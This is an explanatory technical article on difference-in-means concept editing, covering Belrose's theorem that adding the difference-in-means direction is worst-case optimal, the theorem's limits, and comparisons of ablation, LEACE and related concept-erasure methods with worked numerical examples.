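# Difference-in-means concept editing and the claim that it is worst-case optimal

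## The difference-in-means direction and the ways to edit with it

Difference-in-means concept editing changes how a neural network handles a concept, such as whether a statement is true, by altering the numbers the network computes between input and output. A researcher collects examples that have the concept and examples that lack it, averages the network's internal numbers over each group, and subtracts the average without the concept from the average with it. Adding the resulting vector to the network's internal numbers while it runs often makes the network behave as if the concept were present.

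In December 2023 Nora Belrose of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, offered a theoretical explanation in a blog post, *Diff-in-Means Concept Editing is Worst-Case Optimal*. Suppose nobody knows which direction the network uses for a concept, but the network's own linear score for the concept predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess would. Belrose claims that adding the difference-in-means direction then gives the largest guaranteed increase in that score of any direction of the same length.

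The theorem is about adding the direction to the network's state. The post contains no theorem about ablation, the other popular edit, which projects the direction out of that state. Readers can easily think it does, because Belrose opens with an earlier result on erasing concepts and then writes of "interventions" on the direction in general. EleutherAI's companion post describes the result more narrowly, as one about "additive edits".

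### Activations, labels and class means

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which is typically several thousand numbers long. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, short true and false statements about cities and countries. They recorded the layer 15 activation at the full stop, where the model appears to gather information about the whole sentence.

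An activation with two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, and one with several thousand is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. Many researchers suspect that models encode some concepts along directions in this space, so that moving a point one way makes it "more true" or "more French". Such a direction is a weighted combination of many neurons, and no single neuron has to represent the concept. Researchers need to test this hypothesis separately for each concept. Marks and Tegmark found good evidence that the larger LLaMA-2 models encode the truth of simple statements this way.

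To look for such a direction one needs labelled examples. Write X for the activation and Z for the label, with Z = 1 when the concept is present and Z = 0 when it is absent. The average activation of each group is its class mean, and the difference-in-means direction is

δ = E[X | Z = 1] − E[X | Z = 0],

where E stands for the average. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, that the two examples without the concept sat at (0, 0) and (2, 2), and that the two with it sat at (2, 1) and (4, 1). The class means are (1, 1) and (3, 1), so δ = (2, 0). On average the concept moves the first number up by two and leaves the second alone.

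The calculation requires no training, which is part of its appeal, and *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) calls it a widely used technique. The paper also describes a variant that subtracts the mean of the whole dataset when there is no matched set of "without" examples. If every example in the dataset is labeled, this only shortens the vector, because the overall mean lies on the line between the two class means. In the example, the variant gives (3, 1) − (2, 1) = (1, 0).

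δ cannot separate the concept from anything else that differs between the groups on average. True statements about cities tend to pair names that go together, like Beijing and China, so a δ computed from them may partly measure close association. Marks and Tegmark therefore added negated statements ("The city of Beijing is not in China"), in which closely associated names make the statement false. This helps with one confounder, but it doesn't settle whether the model's own concept is the one the labels describe. Belrose's argument starts from this doubt.

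### Reading a concept and changing it

A linear predictor guesses whether the concept is present from a score, β·x + α, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation x, with weights β, plus a constant α. Training, usually by logistic regression, sets β and α to minimize a loss, which is a penalty for wrong or overconfident guesses. Like δ, β is a direction in activation space, but the two directions often differ.

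The four points show why. Scoring along δ here uses only the first number, which is 0 and 2 for the examples without the concept and 2 and 4 for those with it, so one example from each class ties at 2. Scoring along β = (1, −1) instead subtracts the second number from the first. The examples without the concept then both score 0 and those with it score 1 and 3, so the classes separate. Logistic regression trained on these points without regularization would converge to this direction.

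Fisher's linear discriminant, a method from 1936, reaches the same answer by a formula. It multiplies δ by the inverse of Σ, the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among examples of the same class and how far the numbers vary together. For the four points,

Σ = [[1, ½], [½, ½]], and Σ⁻¹δ = (4, −4).

The inverse covariance gives less weight to variation unrelated to the label. Here the two numbers tend to rise and fall together within a class, so subtracting the second from the first reduces the noise in the first. Marks and Tegmark prove that with unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression and Fisher's discriminant find the same direction.

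Yet the second number averages 1 in both classes, so it isn't part of the concept, even though it helps in reading it. Similarly, you can find out how much jam is in a jar by weighing the full jar and subtracting the weight of the glass, but using a lighter glass doesn't change the amount of jam. The best direction for reading a concept may rely on any correlation that helps, but an edit has to change whatever the rest of the network responds to.

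Moving the average example without the concept, at (1, 1), a distance of 2 along δ takes it to (3, 1), the average of the examples with the concept. Moving it the same distance along the classifier's direction, (1, −1), takes it to about (2.4, −0.4), where no example lies. Whether that matters depends on how later layers compute the score. If they use weights (1, −1), the classifier's direction is the better edit, raising the score by 2.8 where δ raises it by 2. If they use weights (1, 2), which also give a higher average score to examples with the concept (5 against 3), δ still raises the score by 2, but the classifier's direction lowers it by 1.4. Someone who doesn't know the weights therefore risks lowering the score by using the classifier's direction, and avoids that risk by using δ.

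Marks and Tegmark drew a similar distinction. They used δ corrected by the inverse covariance to classify new statements of the same kind as the training data, and plain δ to classify other kinds of statement and to intervene on the model. Both kinds of vector are still used for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by editing its activations while it runs. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) defines one steering vector as the difference of means and another as the weights of a trained classifier. It applies both by multiplying the vector by a chosen strength and adding the result to the activations at every generation step.

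### Adding, ablating and erasing

An additive edit adds a fixed multiple of a chosen direction to an activation x. Adding δ once to the example at (2, 2), which lacks the concept, gives (4, 2). Subtracting δ moves an activation away from the concept. Each edit moves every point by the same amount, whatever its label or position.

Directional ablation sets the component of x along δ to zero. Dividing δ by its length gives a unit vector w. The component of x along w is x·w, and removing it leaves x − (x·w)w. With w = (1, 0), the point (2, 2) has a component of 2, so ablation moves it to (0, 2). Points move by different amounts because their components along w differ.

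Linear erasure means changing the activations so that no linear predictor beats a constant guess at the concept. This holds exactly when the two class means are equal. Several edits achieve it, including ablating δ. The companion post gives a gentler one for cases where every example's label is available. When the classes have equally many examples, this edit adds half of δ to each example without the concept and subtracts half of δ from each example with it. It moves the point (2, 2) to (3, 2).

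| Example | Original | δ added | δ ablated | Erased using labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the concept | (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Without the concept | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 2) |
| With the concept | (2, 1) | (4, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| With the concept | (4, 1) | (6, 1) | (0, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Mean without | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Mean with | (3, 1) | (5, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |

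Adding δ to every example leaves the distance between the class means unchanged. A predictor with an adjusted constant can therefore predict the concept as well as before, even though every example now looks more like a case of the concept. Ablation and label-based erasure close the gap between the means, but they move the points by different distances, and how to erase with the least disturbance is a separate question. A theorem about the best direction to add therefore does not necessarily identify the best way to remove a concept. People who train steering vectors also treat the two operations separately. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) describes RePS, a method that trains with addition to bring a concept out and ablation to suppress it.

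The guarantee that no linear predictor beats a constant guess is also limited, because it covers only average loss, and only for convex losses such as the one that logistic regression minimises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a linear score can still rank examples informatively after the class means coincide. Suppose three examples without a concept score 0, 0 and 3, and three with it score 1, 1 and 1. Both groups average 1, but a cut-off at one half still classifies five of the six correctly. The guarantee does not cover nonlinear rules. In the last column of the table, checking whether the second number equals 1 classifies every example correctly.

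### From projection to addition

Ablation came first, in work on bias in word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) trained a linear classifier to detect a property such as gender, projected the embeddings so that the classifier could no longer detect it, and repeated both steps on the projected embeddings with a new classifier each time.

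In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (December 2022) objected that the iterative method generally takes 10 to 15 projections, each of which may damage other information. They attributed this to the choice of direction. A support vector machine, the type of classifier they analysed, takes its direction from points at the edges of the two groups and largely ignores the interior, so most of the points can stay separable after a projection. Their alternative, Mean Projection, ablates the difference between the class means, and one projection was enough to prevent linear classifiers from recovering gender. A nonlinear classifier still reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 85.0% after the iterative method.

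The same paper contains a worst-case result about ablation that is easily confused with Belrose's because the wording is so similar. Haghighatkhah and colleagues proved it for a different method, which replaces each class mean with a Tukey median, a central point that outliers cannot move far. They showed that projecting out the difference between these medians is, up to a constant factor, worst-case optimal for maximising the errors of the best linear classifier afterwards. They gave no such guarantee for the difference of means, and noted that a few outliers can make it perform badly. They still recommended the difference of means, because computing Tukey medians in hundreds of dimensions takes a great deal of computation.

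In June 2023, Belrose, Ravfogel and four others published *LEACE*. They proved that equal class means are necessary as well as sufficient for linear erasure, and derived the edit that achieves it with the smallest average squared change. That October, Marks and Tegmark shifted LLaMA-2's activations along several candidate truth directions instead of erasing them. They found that difference-in-means directions usually changed the model's true-or-false answers more than directions from other probes did, even when the probes classified statements about equally well.

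Belrose's post, subtitled "Explaining a result by Sam Marks and Max Tegmark", took up that finding. Marks and Tegmark thank Belrose for discussing how difference-in-means probing relates to linear erasure, and Belrose thanks Marks for comments on the post. The December date is inferred from the post, which calls a paper of 2 December 2023 "recent". In that paper, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen and Belrose (2023) trained models to make systematic errors in arithmetic whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used simple probes to recover the correct answers from the activations. Belrose mentions the paper because difference-in-means directions had also proved unusually robust for reading concepts when the data changed, which the theorem about adding does not explain.

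## What the theorem says and how it is proved

Suppose a researcher wants to make a model treat a statement as true. The labels Z come from people, who make mistakes and share misconceptions. Even with perfect labels, the model may track something slightly different, such as whether most people would agree with the statement. In the EleutherAI post, Belrose calls the model's own concept Z′ and writes its best linear predictor as a score, η(x) = β·x + α. The researcher has activations and the labels Z, but knows neither Z′ nor β.

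Moving an activation a distance a along a unit vector u changes the score by a(u·β), which is largest when u points along β. A researcher who knew β would therefore choose that direction. Without β, the researcher needs a direction that works for every β the model might plausibly have, so the theorem depends on which values of β count as plausible.

### Which scores are plausible

Belrose requires the model's score to be useful for guessing the researcher's labels, as measured by its average loss. A linear predictor is admissible if its average loss is strictly lower than the trivially attainable loss, a term from *LEACE* for the lowest average loss that a constant score can reach. With equally large classes and the cross-entropy loss used in logistic regression, the best constant score gives every example a predicted probability of 50%, for an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

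The proofs require the loss to be convex, meaning the loss at an average of scores is never more than the average of their losses. The loss must also be monotonic, so that raising the score never increases the loss when the concept is present and never decreases it when the concept is absent. Cross-entropy has both properties, and so does the hinge loss that support vector machines use.

**Theorem 1.** Every admissible predictor has β·δ > 0.

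The product β·δ is the average score of examples with the concept minus the average score of examples without it. So a linear predictor can beat the constant only if it scores examples with the concept higher on average.

To prove this, suppose that β·δ is zero or negative. Replacing every example's score with the average for its class cannot raise the average loss, by Jensen's inequality, which is the convexity property applied to a whole distribution. Next, both class averages are replaced with the overall average. Scores for examples with the concept rise or stay the same, and scores for the others fall or stay the same, so by monotonicity the loss again does not rise. Every example now has the same score, and no constant score can have a loss below the trivially attainable loss. The original predictor's loss was therefore at least the trivially attainable loss, so the predictor was not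 admissible.

*LEACE* contains the step that uses Jensen's inequality, for the case where the class means are equal. Monotonicity extends the argument to scores that rank the two classes in the wrong order.

**Theorem 2.** If β·δ > 0, some rescaling and shift of the score, cβ·x + α with c > 0, is admissible.

The rescaling matters because a score can be higher on average for examples with the concept and still give predictions that are far too confident. Adding a small multiple c of β·x to the best constant changes the average loss at the rate −k(β·δ) per unit of c, where k is the share of examples without the concept multiplied by the slope of their loss at the best constant. For cross-entropy, k is the product of the two class shares, which is ¼ when the classes are equally large. Since k and β·δ are both positive, a small enough positive c takes the loss below that of the best constant.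 Belrose argues by contradiction from the values of c and α that minimise the loss, but the calculation is essentially the same.

Together, the two theorems show that the admissible directions for β are exactly those with β·δ > 0, which make up half of the space. As EleutherAI's companion post explains, the covariance between the activations and the labels is δ times the variance of the labels, so this condition holds exactly when the model's score correlates positively with the labels.

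The admissibility assumption is usually "very weak", as Belrose says, but a correlation between the concepts Z and Z′ does not guarantee that it holds, since it concerns the model's linear score. The concepts could be related only through information that a linear score misses, while the linear score for Z′ is negatively correlated with Z.

### The best direction to add

**Theorem 3.** Among all unit vectors u, the vector δ/‖δ‖ maximises the smallest value of u·β over all admissible predictors.

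The quantity u·β is the directional derivative of the score, or how much the score changes per unit of distance along u. Strictly, "smallest" means the infimum, or greatest lower bound, and it is possible that no predictor reaches it.

Belrose's proof splits β into a part along δ and a part at right angles to it. By Theorem 1, the first part always points the same way as δ, so a step along δ always raises the score. The labels don't restrict the direction of the other part. If the edit direction u has a component at right angles to δ, the model might have opposing weights large enough that the edit lowers the score. Those weights don't affect a step along δ.

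Consider two equally large, normally distributed classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and within-class covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]].

The unit vector along δ is (1, 0). Fisher's direction, the best one for classifying, is (0.78, −0.62). The table shows how a unit step along each would change three scores the model might be using.

| Weights β in the model's score | Labels the score gets right | Effect of a unit step along δ | Effect of a unit step along Fisher's direction |
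|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 64% | +1 | −0.47 |
| (1, 0) | 84% | +1 | +0.78 |
| (1, −0.8) | 95% | +1 | +1.28 |

A researcher who chooses Fisher's direction gets 28% more effect than with δ if the model scores the concept with the weights that best predict the labels. If the model uses the weights (1, 2) instead, the edit backfires. Choosing δ for its guarantee therefore means giving up some effect whenever the model's score resembles a good classifier, and this may happen in language models. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that steering worked better with directions near δ than with those near Fisher's, but that a direction in between sometimes worked better than δ itself.

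The first row also shows why Theorem 2 needs rescaling. With weights (1, 2), the scores of the two classes overlap heavily and many of the mistakes are confident. The average cross-entropy loss is about 0.9, worse than the constant predictor's 0.69, so the score is not admissible. Dividing the weights by four lowers the loss to about 0.64, which makes the score admissible.

### A guarantee of sign, not size

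Dividing the weights by four also divides the effect of the edit by four, so a unit step along δ now raises the score by only 0.25. We can keep shrinking the weights, which has a consequence the post does not discuss.

Any admissible predictor with weights β can be mixed with the best constant in shares t and 1 − t, which gives a predictor with weights tβ. By convexity, the mixture's loss is at most the same weighted average of the two losses. That average is below the trivially attainable loss, so the mixture is also admissible. Because t can be arbitrarily close to zero, some admissible scores barely change after a unit step in any direction, and the guaranteed effect of δ has an infimum of exactly zero.

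No direction can guarantee an increase above zero, because the same shrinking applies to all of them. At least for cross-entropy, every direction other than δ has a guarantee below zero. If u does not point along δ, a step along u would lower the score for some β with β·δ > 0, and Theorem 2 allows that β to be rescaled until it is admissible. So δ is the unique best choice, but its guarantee is only zero. Adding δ is certain to raise the model's score, though the increase could be negligible.

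This argument also fixes a step in the post's proof. Belrose treats the part of β at right angles to δ as "free to take any value", which would make the worst case for any other direction unboundedly bad. With cross-entropy, however, the size of that part is limited when the classes overlap, because large weights produce confident mistakes that increase the loss. The weights (1, 2) in the example are already too large. The worst case for another direction may therefore be only mildly negative, but the theorem only needs it to be negative.

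To guarantee an effect of a certain size, a researcher would have to assume more, for instance that the model's score beats the constant by some minimum margin. This would rule out the nearly constant scores, but also some of the scores on which other directions fail, so δ might no longer be the best direction. A researcher who assumes that the model uses the best possible linear predictor of the labels has only one β left to consider, and should edit along the classifier's direction. The case for δ is therefore strongest when the researcher knows least about how closely the model's concept matches the labels.

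### Where the hinge loss causes trouble

The proof of Theorem 2 requires the loss to be differentiable at the best constant. The post lists the hinge loss among those that meet its conditions, but the hinge loss has corners, and the best constant can be at one. With a score of η, the loss is 1 − η for an example with the concept, reaching zero at η = 1, and 1 + η for an example without it, reaching zero at η = −1. When the concept is rare, the best constant is −1, which is the corner for examples without the concept.

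Suppose that activations are single numbers, with one example of the concept at 1 and three examples without it at −1, 0 and 1. Here δ = 1, so Theorem 2 implies that a score that increases with x should have a lower loss than any constant score. This is false for hinge loss. The constant −1 has a total hinge loss of 2, all of it from the one example with the concept. The two examples at 1 always receive the same score s, and their combined loss is at least (1 − s) + (1 + s) = 2, so no linear predictor can do better than the constant. The implication does hold for cross-entropy on these four points, where the score x − 1.5 has an average loss of 0.43, compared with 0.56 for the best constant.

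*A Note on Support Vector Machine Degeneracy* (Rifkin, Pontil and Verri, 1999) shows that a support vector machine ignores the activations altogether exactly when the mean of the smaller class equals some weighted average of points from the larger class, with no weight above 1/n, where n is the number of examples in the smaller class. Rifkin and colleagues thought this condition so strict that nobody should expect to meet it in practice.

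But Theorem 2 is about single directions, and a single direction can fail much more easily than a whole dataset. In the normally distributed case above, if only one example in ten had the concept, no rescaling of the weights (1, 2) would beat the constant under the hinge loss.

Theorem 3's proof that δ has a worst case of zero, and that no direction has a better one, does not use Theorem 2, so only the uniqueness claim fails. In the one-in-ten case, the scores that Fisher's direction would lower are no longer admissible, so its worst case is also zero and it ties with δ. *LEACE* avoids the problem by restricting its version of this step to losses with bounded derivatives that do not vanish for the wrong class. It then checks that cross-entropy is such a loss.

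### What the assumptions leave out

All three theorems concern a linear score. Suppose instead that a later layer detects the concept only when the first number in the activation is between 2 and 4. Adding (2, 0) then switches the concept on for an activation whose first number is 1, and off for one whose first number is 3. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) provides some evidence that this limitation matters in language models. It reports that adding a difference of means fails for concepts that are present in the activations but encoded nonlinearly.

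The theorems also assume that δ is known exactly, but a researcher must estimate it from a finite sample. Under cross-entropy, every direction except δ lowers some admissible score, so an estimate with any error in its angle does too. How much this matters depends on the size of the error. In the normally distributed example, Fisher's direction is 39 degrees away from δ and can lower scores that get up to 68% of the labels right. An estimate that is 5 degrees off can lower only scores that get less than 54% right, and a score that low would mean that the model's concept had very little to do with the labels.

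Random labelling errors do relatively little harm because they shorten δ without changing its direction. If a fifth of the labels in each of two equally large classes are wrong at random, each class mean moves a fifth of the way towards the other, and δ shrinks to 60% of its length. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, saw roughly this when they swapped labels in the data for steering vectors. Systematic errors did more harm. When the researchers replaced some examples with examples of a different behaviour, the vector turned towards that behaviour, and steering with it began to induce that behaviour too.

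In the theorem, doubling the length of an edit doubles its effect, however far the activation ends up from anything the model normally computes. Later layers may not respond this way. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that as an edit gets stronger, the activation leaves the region that training has shaped, and the rest of the network decodes it less reliably. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) offers some support for this. On questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, moving activations in a straight line produced less natural outputs than moving them along a surface fitted to the model's ordinary activations. Small edits may also have less effect than the theorem implies. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) hypothesizes that successive layers pull a disturbed activation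 back towards a natural one, which could cancel a weak edit.

Theorem 1 does not guarantee specificity, which is its most serious omission for anyone who wants to change one concept and leave the rest alone. It applies to every linear score that helps to predict the labels, whatever that score represents. If the true statements in a dataset happen to be longer than the false ones, and the model has an admissible linear score for length, adding δ is guaranteed to raise the length score too. The theorem's assumptions don't rule out that length is the concept the model actually uses, so protecting against every possible Z′ requires moving all of them at once, including length.

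In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a confounder of this kind. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and skewed the examples so that about 90% came from a single cluster of topics. They then computed a steering vector by subtracting the average of all the class means from the mean of the target class. The vector pointed largely along the topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its steering score was 46% lower than with balanced data. Removing the vector's topic component restored the score to its former level.

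That remedy requires knowing which direction is the confounder. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) does include specificity in its goal. It proves that a method called dual steering changes the target concept while disturbing other concepts as little as possible, under certain conditions, one of which is that the researcher already has a suitable linear probe for the concept. Belrose's theorem is for researchers who cannot be sure that their probe matches the model's representation of the concept.

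## Removing a concept: ablation compared with LEACE

Linear erasure requires equal class means. Ablating δ makes them equal, but so do many other edits. LEACE is the affine edit that does so with the smallest mean squared change.

### Which edits erase a concept

Theorems 1 and 2 show why the means have to be equal. If they are, then by the Jensen's inequality argument behind Theorem 1, no linear predictor can beat the best constant predictor. If they differ, δ is not zero, so a score with weights β = δ has β·δ > 0. By Theorem 2, some rescaling of that score beats the best constant predictor under cross-entropy. *LEACE* also proves an equivalent condition, zero covariance between the activations and the labels, which for a binary concept means that δ is zero.

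An affine edit replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. It changes the difference between the class means from δ to Pδ, so it erases the concept exactly when Pδ = 0. Ablation meets this condition because it removes the component along δ, which maps δ to zero. Replacing every activation with the same vector also meets it but destroys all the other information in the activations, so the difficulty is in preserving that information while erasing the concept.

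Every affine edit that erases a concept by subtracting multiples of δ has the form

x − δ·[v·(x − m)] / (v·δ).

The vector v acts as a probe that determines how much of δ to subtract, and the edit subtracts nothing at the reference point m. Any v with v·δ ≠ 0 works. Ablation uses v = δ and m = 0.

The choice of a single direction to ablate is much more constrained. In the earlier example of two normally distributed classes with means (1, 0) and (−1, 0), Fisher's direction gets 95% of the labels right. Projecting it out only shrinks the gap between the means from 2 to 1.25, and a new classifier can still get 68% right. This is why methods that ablate a classifier's direction have to repeat the process, while ablating δ works in one step.

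Imperfect labels are also a bigger problem for erasure than for addition. Adding δ raises the model's score for its own concept Z′ whenever that score is admissible. Ablating δ erases the researcher's labels Z, but it erases Z′ only if the mean difference for Z′ lies along δ. If examples with and without Z′ differed by (2, 1) on average, ablation would leave a difference of (0, 1), which a linear predictor could still use.

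### How LEACE keeps the edit small

Let μ be the mean of all the activations and Σ their total covariance, which includes the variation between the classes as well as within them. For a binary concept, LEACE is

x − δ·[δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Like ablation, LEACE subtracts a multiple of δ, but it sets the amount using the probe v = Σ⁻¹δ and the reference point μ. The probe points along Fisher's direction, which is the same for the total and within-class covariances, so LEACE measures the concept with a good classifier.

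The general formula, which also covers concepts with more than two classes, is

x − W⁺QW(x − μ).

Here W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. The result is usually an oblique projection, which moves points at a slant to the surface they land on. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest place on a given surface, but erasure doesn't require a particular surface, and LEACE chooses one that gives a smaller mean squared change.

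In the example, the total covariance is [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]] and the overall mean is zero. Ablation maps (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). LEACE maps it to (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing the first number with its best linear prediction from the second. The second number has the same average in both classes, so this prediction restores part of the first number without restoring the concept.

| Edit | Result for (x₁, x₂) | Mean squared change | Needs the label of each activation it edits |
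|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | (0, x₂) | 2 | No |
| LEACE | (0.8x₂, x₂) | 1.36 | No |
| Oracle LEACE | (x₁ − 1, x₂) with the concept, (x₁ + 1, x₂) without | 1 | Yes |

LEACE is optimal for a family of distance measures at once, including ones that weight changes in some directions more heavily than others. The proof treats each coordinate as a separate regression problem, so giving one coordinate more weight doesn't change the best solution for any of them.

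*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ablation and LEACE are the same edit when the activations have zero mean (μ = 0) and an identity covariance matrix (Σ = I), meaning that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. Slightly weaker conditions are enough. The mean must have no component along δ, and Σδ must be a multiple of δ. Neither condition holds automatically in a neural network, so the result shows when ablation is the smallest edit, but not that it usually is.

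Gaintseva and colleagues also derive an edit that swaps a concept with its absence. It subtracts twice as much as LEACE, which reverses the sign of the representation's covariance with the label. In the example, it maps (x₁, x₂) to (1.6x₂ − x₁, x₂), which swaps the class means. Their more general method, MidSteer, also handles pairs of concepts that do not cover the whole dataset and changes that should go in only one direction.

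A smaller edit does not necessarily preserve more information. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) proves that if two projections send the same directions to zero, a linear classifier retrained without regularization makes the same predictions after either one. In the example, both edits preserve only the information in x₂, because 0.8x₂ adds nothing to it. The choice between ablation and LEACE matters when the later layers stay frozen, because those layers were trained on the original activations.

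### Using the labels, and a warning

Oracle LEACE is the label-based edit that moves each class half of δ towards the other when the classes are equally large. EleutherAI's companion post gives its general formula for a binary concept as

x + (p − Z)δ,

where p is the share of examples with the concept. If only a tenth of the examples have the concept, those examples move by −0.9δ and the rest by 0.1δ. The formula comes from predicting the activations from the label by linear regression and keeping what the prediction misses, with a constant added to preserve the overall mean.

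The post warns that this edit can make the concept easier to extract nonlinearly. Suppose each activation is a single whole number, the classes are the same size, and δ = 0.6. After the edit, every example without the concept ends in .3 and every example with it ends in .7. The class means are equal, but the decimal now identifies the label, even for examples whose activations were identical before the edit. In preliminary experiments at EleutherAI, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited this way often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data.

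Ordinary LEACE and ablation cannot add information about the label, because each applies the same function to every activation without using the label. Oracle LEACE edits each activation using its label, so the edits can leave a pattern that reveals the label. EleutherAI therefore suggests the oracle version mainly for frozen models, which cannot learn that pattern.

### How much damage each method does

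*LEACE* (2023) describes the best-known comparison in language models. The researchers erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several models. They worked through the layers in order, fitting each eraser to activations that the previous erasures had changed. They compared LEACE with SAL (spectral attribute removal), which projects out all the directions in which the class means differ. For a binary concept, SAL is the same as ablating δ.

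In LLaMA-7B, the loss on ordinary text rose from 0.69 bits per byte to 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL. Erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. The loss after SAL was worse than the 2.90 that a predictor using only token frequencies would score. In Pythia-12B, an open model from EleutherAI, even LEACE raised the loss above that of such a predictor, to 3.20 compared with 2.66.

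Both methods remove all the linear information about the labels, so *LEACE* attributes SAL's extra loss to damage to other information. That is plausible, but SAL lacks both the covariance correction and the centring on the mean, and the experiment does not show how much each contributed. LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen activations, and in some models they grew from layer to layer until the computation failed. The researchers fixed this by blending in some of SAL's projection whenever LEACE would have increased the total variance. The blend still erases the concept because both projections send the mean differences to zero.

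A newer test found a smaller difference. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, removed grammatical properties from BERT, an older language model from Google. Removing the grammatical relations between words lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 79% with ablation of the mean differences, and to 87% with LEACE. Removing broad parts of speech lowered it to 87% and 90%, respectively. Probes could recover about equally little of the removed properties after either method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying ablation of the mean differences first, because it takes less computation.

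### Why zero is the wrong reference point

Ablation sets the component along δ to zero, which is appropriate only if zero represents the absence of the concept. This problem doesn't show in the example because its activations centre on the origin. If every first number were 10 higher, the class means would be (11, 0) with the concept and (9, 0) without it. Ablation would move both to (0, 0), far from any normal activation, and the mean squared change would rise from 2 to 102. The mean squared change under LEACE would still be only 1.36, because LEACE centres on the mean.

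Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, propose a simple correction. After ablating δ, they restore the component that examples without the concept have on average:

x − (w·x)w + (w·μ₀)w,

where w is the unit vector along δ and μ₀ is the mean of the examples without the concept. In the shifted example, this sets the first number to 9, for a mean squared change of 3. Adding αδ then gives a dial: α = 0 puts the component at the average for examples without the concept, and α = 1 at the average for examples with it. They call the whole procedure affine concept editing.

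One recurrent model, which reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, produced nonsense after plain ablation but coherent text after the corrected edit. Marshall and colleagues inspected the activations and concluded that ablation was too strong an intervention in that model.

They had also hoped that LEACE would make a given dial setting have the same effect on every input. In preliminary experiments it did not help, and in many cases it made the effect less consistent. They do not explain why, but one possible reason is geometric. If later layers score the concept with weights (1, 0), corrected ablation gives every input the same score, while LEACE leaves a score that varies with 0.8x₂. That variation is unrelated to the labels on average, but it may still push the model in opposite directions on different inputs.

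With weights (1, −0.8), which lie along Fisher's direction, LEACE instead makes the score constant and ablation leaves it varying. Which edit controls individual inputs better therefore depends on the model's own weights, which are also the unknown in Belrose's theorem. If those weights lay closer to δ than to Fisher's direction, that would explain the disappointing results with LEACE, but nobody has tested this inference in these models.

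### What equal means leave behind

Two classes can have the same mean and still differ. If a number averages zero in both but varies twice as widely in one, its size helps predict the class even though its sign does not. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that after either projection or LEACE, information about a concept could remain in the covariance of an image model's representations, where a quadratic classifier recovered it.

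*Erasing the Wrong Thing* measured how much information about an attribute can remain after erasure, using photographs of faces and four image models. It reported AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example with the attribute above a random example without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After LEACE, linear classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55 on new photographs, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

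The rest of the edited model is a nonlinear network, so it may be able to use the information that remains. For example, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to erase a measure of an object's spatial extent after the first block of the network. This reduced the variance in the measure that a linear probe could explain from 90% to zero. One attention step later, the probe explained 91%, almost exactly as much as in the unedited model. The network had rebuilt the linear representation from information that the edit had left in place.

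*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a stronger eraser, which removed gender from representations of short biographies. Three kinds of nonlinear classifier then scored within about 3 percentage points of the accuracy of always guessing the more common gender, though a different kind might do better. Erasing more than the difference in means can also backfire. In *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025), LEACE consistently made it harder for image classifiers to learn the erased labels, but one type of network learned them more easily after an edit that also targeted quadratic information than after any other erasure method.

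### Leakage within subgroups

Linear information can also survive within parts of the dataset. Suppose 80% of patients with a chest tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20% of patients without a tube. A score of 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise contains no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis implies, but it averages 0.8 for patients with a tube and 0.2 for the others. Subtracting 0.6 from the score of every patient with a tube makes the averages equal. But among patients with a collapsed lung, the score is now 0.4 with a tube and 1 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell who has a tube.

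*Erasing the Wrong Thing* proves that some leakage of this kind is unavoidable. If two labels are associated, and erasing one across the whole dataset leaves a linear signal for the other, then linear information about the erased label must remain within at least one of the groups defined by the other label. Holstege and colleagues designed SPLINCE to preserve a task's linear signal during erasure, so it cannot avoid this leakage.

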